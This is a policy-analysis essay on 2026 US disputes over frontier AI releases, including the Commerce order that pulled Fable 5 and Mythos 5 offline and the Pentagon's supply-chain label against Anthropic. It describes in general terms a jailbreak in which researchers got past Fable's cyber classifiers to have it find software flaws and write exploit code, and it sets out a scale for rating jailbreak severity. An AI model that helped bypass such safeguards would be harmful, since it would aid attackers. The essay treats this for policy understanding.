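Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked for a time in the Trump administration, thinks that by mid-June every frontier developer needed explicit government approval in practice. He argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that a developer who read the June executive order and listened to officials would nonetheless have felt free to launch. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, had even praised OpenAI for widely releasing a model he considered about as capable as Mythos. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the directive against Fable 5 the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed.

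That contradiction is more political than legal. The disclaimer covers only the order's section on pre-release testing and doesn't limit the Commerce Department's separate powers under export law. Still, a company planning a launch would have learned little from the published policy.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government had created a licensing system with no formal tests and no agreed threshold for danger. Without a published standard, neither side in the argument over Fable's jailbreak could show that the other was wrong. Gold reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, had seen the research and thought it came nowhere near justifying the government's reaction. Sacks found it hard to see how anyone could call the jailbreak minor.

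Companies were also unsure which agency was directing policy. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports this uncertainty, and says that the order to Anthropic came from Commerce while the request to limit GPT-5.6 came from the White House. Commerce eased its block on Mythos for a list of specific organisations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The government then approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one. The law firm Steptoe notes that their names were secret and that nobody else could apply. Brad Carson had already complained that decisions were "personalized". He accepts that a government should be able to recall a dangerous model, but wants it to act openly and fairly.

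Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, also accepts that national security requires discretion, but she wrote in an essay that Gold quotes, "What is striking is the absence of any meaningful process". Ball makes the same point by comparison with the FDA, which can refuse a drug only for reasons set out in its statute. The FDA must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Anthropic said the government gave it no specific details of the security concern. A lawsuit followed, so it was possible to go to court, but a developer that doesn't know why an agency stopped its model can't easily fix the fault or contest the decision.

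Outsiders also could not tell what the government wanted. Ball, quoted by Steptoe, could not decide whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Transformer reports that an official told Axios the model had to stay offline until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic couldn't meet that condition by changing Fable, and a theory of bargaining applies only when one side can meet the other's demand.

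### Regulation by deal

US officials had previously made policy through improvised decisions about single companies. During the 2008 financial crisis, they rescued or sold failing firms one at a time. They arranged the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns to JP Morgan with $30 billion of government support, and forced shareholders in the insurer AIG to give up their interest to the government. The law professors Steven Davidoff (later Davidoff Solomon) and David Zaring called this "Regulation by Deal" in a 2009 article. According to their summary, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Davidoff & Zaring on the government’s response to the financial crisis*, officials used contracts to avoid some legal constraints and often cared more about finishing the current deal than about consistency, but while they sometimes stretched the law, they never truly broke it.

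*Transactional Administration* (Davidoff Solomon and Zaring, 2018) describes how such deals escape challenge. Officials find a "legal hook", an existing power that lets them act without public notice or comment. They negotiate in private and disclose the deal once it is done, when it is too late to object. Courts are reluctant to interfere in an emergency, and judges in Delaware and New York refused to block the Bear Stearns sale. The company may fear reprisals if it sues, and a competitor harmed by the deal may prefer to seek a deal of its own.

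This gives the critics a rival explanation of why a government's decisions last. In Moe and Howell's theory, an order stands because its opponents can't assemble a majority, whereas a deal can stand because the companies best placed to challenge it want to stay on good terms with the officials who made it. Officials also negotiate each deal separately, so a developer can't safely predict the next one from the last.

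Davidoff Solomon and Zaring would accept fast deals in a financial collapse, but in ordinary times they propose that officials disclose each deal, allow time for scrutiny, rely on a reasonable reading of a statute and treat similar companies alike. These tests are also useful for the Fable order because, although it was a command, it put pressure on Anthropic to make a deal. According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce sent the letter in secret, and the public could read it only when Bloomberg published it four days later. The 90-minute deadline left no time for scrutiny, and lawyers still dispute the order's basis in export law.

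Whether the two companies were treated equally is harder to judge. OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, although OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. But OpenAI had not launched its model yet, while Anthropic had launched Fable 5 and, according to an official, had resisted the administration's efforts to make it pause.

The comparison with 2008 has another weakness. The failing firms needed public money, whereas the AI developers mainly needed the government to leave their models online. A bank that refused a rescue might have collapsed on its own, but Anthropic's immediate problem came from the government's order.

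### The law on informal pressure

A request can work as well as an order if the company fears what will follow a refusal. US courts limit such pressure mainly through the First Amendment. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had pressured distributors not to carry books it found objectionable. Under that ruling, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, an official can't do indirectly what the law bars her from doing directly.

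The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, had coerced companies she regulated into cutting ties with it because of its advocacy. The justices unanimously held that such coercion would violate the First Amendment. They had to assume the allegations were true because the case had not reached trial (*A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case*, The Regulatory Review, 2024).

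The NRA won on the principle but got no remedy against Vullo. An appeals court later found her immune because the law had been unclear when she acted, according to Devdiscourse's *US Supreme Court won't revive NRA free speech suit against NY ex-official*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Won't Review NRA's Qualified Immunity Case* that the Supreme Court let that ruling stand in February 2026.

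To use *Vullo*, a developer would have to show that officials coerced it rather than merely persuaded it, and that they were trying to punish or suppress its speech. Anthropic makes this kind of claim in its separate dispute with the Pentagon, alleging that the department labelled it a supply chain risk partly because of its views on AI safety. By mid-May, a court had let the label stand while the case continued, according to Fortune (2026).

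A request to delay a model because hackers might misuse it would be much harder to challenge on these grounds. Its stated purpose is security, and no court has settled whether a model counts as speech. If the developer complies, there may never be a lawsuit. The law on coercion restrains the worst threats, but it doesn't establish who may hold back a model or by what procedure.

### Where the models fit badly

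Even with clear procedures, a dispute over an AI model would differ from one between Congress and a president. A developer can go bankrupt or move its business abroad, and the government can cancel its contracts, none of which is true of Congress. A developer's control over its model comes from ownership and contract. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that military suppliers routinely restrict by contract how the armed forces may use their products. Such a restriction gives the supplier bargaining power but no share in public authority. Howell's game and Cameron's account of vetoes therefore apply least well, because both depend on constitutional voting rules and a developer has nothing like the two-thirds vote that limits a president. Segerson and Miceli's model still applies because they designed it for a firm.

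Formal models that let somebody correct a mistake later, such as Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani's, which includes a power of withdrawal, do not fit published weights well, because these cannot be withdrawn. The bargaining model needs only different numbers. In the licensing example, the regulator expected to gain 24 by waiting for a rule. If publication cuts the rule's value to the regulator from 60 to 10, the regulator expects to gain only 4 by waiting and will settle for much less. None of this applied to Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6, which stayed on their developers' servers.

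The stakes can also change before a dispute ends. OpenAI had a model on par with Mythos two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so keeping Mythos offline was already worth less. This is a particular problem for the view that disputes depend on safety evidence. In that section's example, the regulator had to be 90 percent sure that a model was safe because an unsafe release would mean a loss of 90. Suppose a rival launches an equally capable model, so that releasing the first could add only 30 of extra harm. The regulator would then need to be only 75 percent sure. If it was 88 percent sure after one test, it would lift its ban with no new evidence about that model.

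Rivals also complicate bargaining between one developer and one regulator. In an earlier example, the prospect of a shutdown that would cost the developer 15 raised the highest cost it would accept from 40 to 55. If rivals would also take customers worth 10 during the shutdown, that limit rises to 65, although the regulator has done nothing more. Rivals may also offer terms that the blocked developer would refuse. A shutdown also makes audience costs difficult to measure, since customers may leave only because they need a model that works.

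Officials also depend on companies for much of what they know, including the warnings about Mythos and the report of Fable's jailbreak. Sacks at first played down the warnings about Mythos by suggesting that Anthropic had a habit of raising false alarms. Ball adds that senior officials then had to judge the jailbreak with little time or technical background. This objection most weakens Carpenter and Ting's model, in which the regulator knows how to interpret the test results. It also weakens the numerical version of Howell's game, which assumes that each side knows what the others want.

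### The case for keeping the models

The reply is that a game-theoretic model requires only actors, possible moves and consequences, and a probability can represent uncertainty about the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gains 20 if it launches an AI model without asking and nobody objects, but loses 40 if the government shuts the model down. If the developer asks first, it faces a delay but is guaranteed a gain of 12. Launching without asking is better only if the chance of a shutdown is below about 13 percent. After officials have shut down one AI model, many developers would estimate a higher chance than that and ask first.

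A vague threat can produce predictable caution, and OpenAI's compliance over GPT-5.6 is consistent with this. Moe and Howell also built their theory on unclear constitutional powers. The critics' complaint applies more strongly to the neat diagrams than to the basic idea that vague threats can produce caution. But a developer can't assign a probability to a government action it has never imagined, and an export order against a chatbot may have been one.

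Secrecy alone doesn't prove that authority is unsettled. Zaring (2023) observes in *The Corporatist Foundations of Financial Regulation* that US bank supervision is secret and that courts don't review it, yet banks prosper under it. However, banks deal with established supervisors, which AI developers lacked in June.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) apply the separation of powers directly to AI in *The Digital Gorilla*. They treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They trace five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) among the four actors and propose checks and balances to stop any one from dominating. Their claim is about what these systems do in society and doesn't require them to be conscious or have legal personhood.

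The paper shows that constitutional ideas can help people design institutions for AI, but it only weakly supports using those ideas to predict a release dispute. The new actor it considers is the AI system, whereas the disputes of 2026 were between developers and officials. Its advice on how to divide power also isn't evidence that anyone has divided it.

### Few cases and secret talks

The two main US disputes over release both began in June 2026, under the same administration. With so few cases, it is possible to find support for almost any of the five accounts. Fable's return could mean that Commerce gained by acting first, that the two sides struck a bargain, or that a new safety filter reassured officials. The view that there were no rules is especially easy to fit to events after the fact, because every irregularity seems to confirm it.

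Much of the record also comes from anonymous officials and from the companies themselves. The day after the order, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that the public had few facts and considered this a rule-of-law problem in itself. Anthropic has since called its arrangement with the government a possible "template for effective global coordination", according to the Economic Security Project. Anthropic may believe this, but it also had a reason to speak well of the arrangement, because Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose its restrictions.

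### Signs that the rules have settled

Researchers could test this view fairly by asking export lawyers, former officials and developers' staff, before a launch, to write down which office will decide, on what grounds and how long it will take. If they mostly agree and turn out to be right, authority is settled in practice, even without a statute. If their answers vary widely or are mostly wrong, that would support the view without relying on hindsight. Asking only whether the government will allow the launch wouldn't be enough, because people can understand a court's procedure and still not know how it will rule.

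The critics' view would gain support if agencies contradicted one another about who decides, or if a model's treatment changed when an official left or a quarrel ended. Gold reports that Trump told Axios in June that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat, but "a week ago, maybe" he did. Such a quick reversal fits the critics' view, although he may have learned something from the talks then under way between the company and the administration.

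Consistent practice would be evidence against the critics' view. One office might treat several developers the same way and give each a written reason, or both sides might obey a court ruling on what export law covers. A statute with standards and a defined process, which Lawfare urged Congress to pass, would also be evidence against the critics if agencies followed it. The critics could be right about June and wrong about later launches, because the government finished its testing framework only in August. The administration kept that framework secret, so outsiders would have to judge it by whether similar models went through the same steps.

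## Does acting first decide the outcome? The Fable 5 shutdown and the Pentagon dispute

The US government acted alone against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Department of Defense barred the company's Claude models from defence work, and in June the Commerce Department sent the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Commerce withdrew its controls after 18 days. The defence exclusion was still in force in late November, although Anthropic had been fighting it in court since March. This difference suggests that acting first does not by itself decide the outcome.

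### From a restricted release to a shutdown

Anthropic restricted the technology before any agency did. In April it gave only selected partners access to Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work, although no law stopped it from selling the model to everyone. Officials soon treated Mythos as a matter for the whole government. In May Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research, called it "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

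On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners, and Fable 5 went to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin, and accepted that users would find the refusals annoying. Before the launch, US and British government testers, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

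Two days after the launch, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials had reason to take the warning seriously because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

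The letter arrived on the evening of Friday 12 June, and by about 10 pm users had lost access.

The two sides disagree much less about the launch than about 11 and 12 June. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned date several times and nobody had objected. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which follows Politico's reporting, also dates the officials' worries to soon after the launch. A source familiar with the government's thinking did accuse Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" about the release, but the complaint was that it had dismissed the jailbreak as isolated.

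| Point in dispute | Anthropic and sources close to it | Officials and sources close to them |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the order | A call at 1 pm on 12 June gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat | Officials had already spent hours asking the company to act |
| The request | Take both models down | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable |
| Amodei's response | He explained that the bypass was narrow | He refused, so the order was a last resort |
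| Seriousness of the bypass | It exposed minor flaws that other models can find | It could make a cyber weapon work |
| Use by a Chinese-linked group | The White House never raised it | Officials suspected that it had already happened |

The order of events matters for the rival theories. If officials asked first and Amodei refused, the letter was part of an existing negotiation, but if the company's first notice was an ultimatum, Commerce acted alone from the start. Both versions come mostly from unnamed people with a stake in which is believed, although David Sacks gave the government's version under his own name.

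### What the letter ordered

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. It required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties. It did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a republished Bloomberg report.

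Commerce sends is-informed letters fairly regularly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they usually go to makers of chips and chip equipment, name particular customers in China, and often precede a public rule. Anthropic also received an is-informed letter, but it did not single out a suspect customer, and it covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees.

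Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military intelligence, which lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for that worry, but nobody had previously used the regulation to restrict foreign persons from every country. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would make possible.

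### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers also disagree about what Commerce was controlling. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) considered three possibilities in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

Export law applies most easily to the model's weights, but customers never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix whatever worried the government.

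Commerce could instead control the models' answers. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify. Harvard Law Review doubts that this theory can justify the letter, which named the two models but did not identify the controlled items their answers would help anyone make. Commerce would also be restricting answers the models had not yet given.

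That leaves access to the running model, which the letter restricted. Giving access to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's advisory opinions on cloud software had already suggested that access is not an export, and in 2016 the bureau added that potential access alone is not a release. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover such use, though legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

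Another statute would not clearly have served the government better. Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Rozenshtein called the export-law framework at least plausible on its face, but the Harvard Law Review was more doubtful.

None of this helped Anthropic in June, because the letter took effect long before a court could judge it.

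### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the fullest official explanation in July. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was CAISI's job. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve such a letter, although they would review a licence application.

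Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with two other reports. Amazon contacted officials on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday, which left little time for a new evaluation, although CAISI may have drawn on tests from before the launch. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government may have thought the underlying model was so dangerous that even very strong safeguards left too much risk, but Kessler did not make that argument in the reported testimony.

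Anthropic answered that the bypass had given users nothing new. It said it had run the tasks in Amazon's report on other models, and that several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. It also said that every model it tried could reproduce the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, in a dispute about its own product. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, agreed that the government had overreacted, though she had received Amazon's report from Anthropic.

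Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, nobody could launch a frontier model. Anthropic complied with the order while disputing it.

Anthropic and the government could agree on every test result and still disagree about the risk, because they were assessing different things. Anthropic looked at the information the bypass produced, which was ordinary. Officials seem to have worried about the abilities the filters still blocked, since Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos 5. A bypass that yields only harmless information may still show that somebody could find a worse one. Comparisons with weaker models can't settle that question, because those models have no Mythos-level abilities for a better jailbreak to expose. An administration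 official told Axios that the other models on the market did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. I think the government had a better argument on this point than it made in public, but one narrow bypass is weak evidence that a serious one was close.

### The return and its price

Senior Anthropic engineers flew to Washington the weekend after the order, and talks continued for about two and a half weeks. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for users the government had approved.

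On 30 June Lutnick announced the end of the controls on both models. He cited his bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a controlled item reaching someone who shouldn't have it. Fable was available again the next day.

According to Lutnick's letter, as DW relayed it from Reuters, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The terms in DW's summary include no deadline and no test that a model must pass. The June letter no longer binds Anthropic, but Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions.

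The most concrete concession was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. By Anthropic's own figures, it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When that happens, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic also published its own commitments. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign engineers to help them. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power for government research. Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It had already cooperated with US agencies on testing for nearly two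 years, so nobody outside the talks can tell exactly how much the order added.

### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

Anthropic attributed part of the trouble to the lack of an agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It began drafting a common scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
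| Breadth | It works for only a few narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works almost at once |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | The method is already public |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two criteria, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique exposed only one kind of borderline behaviour. An official who expected the bypass to lead to worse ones might object that the scale rates only the jailbreak already found and leaves out the model's power. With these criteria, the two sides could have described the bypass in the same terms in June, but they probably would still have disagreed.

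In the draft, Anthropic also promised to start countermeasures immediately against the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to damage power grids or banks. It did not propose a score at which a government should take a model offline.

### The lawsuit and the hearing

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that the order exceeded Commerce's authority and that the model and its answers count as informational materials. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the urgency from the case.

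Congress held Kessler's hearing but passed nothing about the order. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. The bureau was requesting $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, so it wanted the committee's support. As Chiou and Rothenberg's theory implies, this gives members more influence than a formal vote to repeal an order would suggest, but there is no public sign that this influence affected the outcome in June.

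### The Pentagon's supply chain label

The dispute with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about how the department could use a model that Anthropic was already selling to it. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. In September 2025, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

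Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to drop those as well. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 6 March the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the court's opinion. Contractors had to stop using Claude in defence work too.

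The department could have let the relationship end through ordinary procurement, but the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that it invoked a rarely used security law instead. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that a customer who dislikes a model can decline to buy it without making a declaration that damages the seller's reputation. The department's answer, as Michael gave it, is that its contractors build weapons, so a model they may not use for weapons development is a risk to its supply chain.

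The department issued two designations under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: designation blocked | 8 April: designation stays in force |
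| Main ruling | 27 August: designation set aside | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the first statute did not cover a company that openly enforces the limits in its contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment. She wrote that it had acted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, without any articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

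The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the beginning. When it refused to suspend the second designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to MeriTalk. Its September ruling depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate." The statute covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks manipulates it, whatever the company's motives. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

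Most AI developers train their models to refuse something, so under the majority's reading any of them could become a supply chain risk if the department wanted the refused task. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October, when it asked for a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

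### How far acting first explains the outcomes

On the first-mover view, a model forced offline should return on terms close to those the agency first wanted. Sacks's account fits this, since officials wanted the jailbreak fixed or the model withdrawn, and Fable came back with the jailbreak fixed. But the official who spoke to Axios described a larger aim, that models at the level of Mythos should wait until the government's own security was strong enough, and eighteen days was little time to achieve that. Commerce also dropped the licence requirement entirely, and Fortune (2026) judged that the market had returned to where it stood before the order. The prediction therefore holds only if Commerce had the narrower aim, and no published document shows which aim it had on 12 June.

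Congress and the courts move slowly, which explains why Fable stayed offline for more than two weeks but not why it came back, since Commerce reversed itself before either had acted.

The Pentagon's exclusion looks like a better example because it has outlasted eight months of litigation. After losing in California, the department also behaved roughly as Howell's model predicts. It kept relying on the statute that had survived, and *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that it reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic under that statute on 3 June. But it did not ask Anthropic for any less, and the practical ban on Claude in defence work stayed the same, although its legal basis narrowed.

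By acting alone, the department was able to reject Claude with an order that lasted, but it didn't get what it had demanded, which was Claude without the two restrictions. In late November it had no contract on those terms, and Michael said it wasn't using Claude for "war activities" at all. CNBC had reported that the military used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran even after the talks collapsed, which suggests that the department gave up something useful.

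### Why one dispute settled and the other did not

Bargaining theory explains the contrast better. The Fable order cut Anthropic off from every customer for its newest public model, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the conditions as what Anthropic had to accept to get back online. The defence exclusion removed one customer and some of that customer's suppliers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would lose 30 by giving way in either dispute, but that without a deal it would lose 50 over Fable and 20 over the defence contract. It would then settle the Fable dispute and fight the defence one.

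The real figures are uncertain. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. But it raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, so the label did not cut it off from investors. The company may also have cared about its two restrictions for their own sake and refused almost regardless of the financial loss, which would have led to the same outcome.

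The two disputes also differed in what the government stood to lose by waiting. Rozenshtein observed in June that a long ban on a frontier model could damage confidence in the whole US AI industry, so Commerce had its own reason to settle. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to replace Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Both terms made it easier for the department to wait.

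Cameron's bargaining theory implies that a refusal can win a better offer, but Anthropic's refusal in February brought the designation, and its refusal in June, if Sacks is right that there was one, brought the export letter within hours. Two refusals are far too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that officials either didn't see a refusal as a sign that Anthropic needed better terms, or thought that punishing the company would make other developers more cooperative.

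### How much the evidence mattered

The final steps of the Fable case fit the evidence account fairly well. Amazon's report came before the restriction, the new classifier came before the restriction was lifted, and Lutnick's announcement referred to the risks the models now presented. Anthropic and the government had reviewed Amazon's report together, which should have made agreement easier.

The Mythos exemption is harder to explain by new evidence about the model, because Commerce released Mythos 5 to approved users without any reported improvement in its safeguards. The decision makes sense if the danger depends on who has the model. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 on the same day may also have influenced the decision. Because several things changed that week, the dates alone can't show which one led the government to act.

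Almost no test result could have settled the Pentagon dispute, because both sides knew which tasks Claude would refuse and disagreed about who should decide. A smaller, factual question was whether Anthropic might secretly alter Claude to block a military operation that the department thought its contract allowed. Tests of Claude's current behavior could not answer that question, since it depended on what Anthropic would do in a future war. The appeals court called the department's fear reasonable, while Judge Lin found no basis for expecting sabotage.

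### What Commerce could order and what it had to ask for

By acting alone, Commerce gained time and a reputation for being willing to act. When a member of Congress asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that companies would no longer "screw with the White House". If Kessler and the Axios source are right, the order had its largest effect on developers that were never sent a letter.

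The government could forbid access with an export letter, but it needed Anthropic's cooperation for anything constructive, such as training a classifier, lending engineers to government testers or supplying computing power. It also couldn't easily use such a letter to secure early access to a model that didn't exist yet. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law. That novelty gave the government another reason to prefer an agreement, because if a court had ruled that access is not an export, the government would have lost both the order and the ability to threaten another one.

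### A case that would separate the accounts

A more informative case would involve a model on its developer's servers and an agency that writes down its demands before it acts. The developer would refuse to negotiate and go to court, while the model and its safeguards stayed the same. If the agency kept the shutdown in place until it got its original terms, acting first would be the main explanation for the outcome. If it accepted less because the shutdown was hurting customers or the industry, the outcome would support the bargaining view. If it withdrew the order because independent testers found little danger, with no concession from the developer, the case would be the best example so far of the evidence account.

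The Pentagon litigation could provide part of this test sooner. If the full appeals court strikes down the remaining designation, the department will lose its legal basis for the exclusion but can still choose not to buy Claude. It might then accept Anthropic's two restrictions, which would suggest that its demand had depended on the order. If it keeps refusing and buys from another company, the order had little to do with the disagreement about terms.

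## What do negotiated settlements settle? GPT-5.6, pre-release review and the White House accord

The government took Fable 5 offline with an order. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because officials asked it to, and in September six companies signed an accord with the White House, though no law required it. The executive order of 2 June on pre-release review also depends on developers' consent. In these last three cases, officials had a harsher measure available or under discussion, so the cases help test how much officials can get by threatening a developer that is formally free to refuse.

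### The order of 2 June and the draft it replaced

Developers were already giving the government early access when President Trump signed the order. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements dating from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. One day earlier, journalists had reported that the administration was considering a mandatory review because of Mythos. Five agreements take longer than a day to negotiate, so the talks must have begun before that report. The companies may have volunteered to avoid a rule, as the timing suggests, but they may have wanted the government's help with testing anyway.

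A draft of the order in May set the review at 90 days. The White House withdrew it over concerns that it would make US companies less competitive with China, according to Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026), which cites the Council on Foreign Relations. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes the draft as mandatory and repeats press reports about the lobbying, which the White House has not confirmed. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted 14 days, while Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks reportedly lobbied Trump directly before he dropped the draft. Both sites rely mostly on other people's reporting, so these details are uncertain. If they are right, the final order made the review voluntary and cut it from 90 days to 30, which was still more than twice as long as the two developers wanted.

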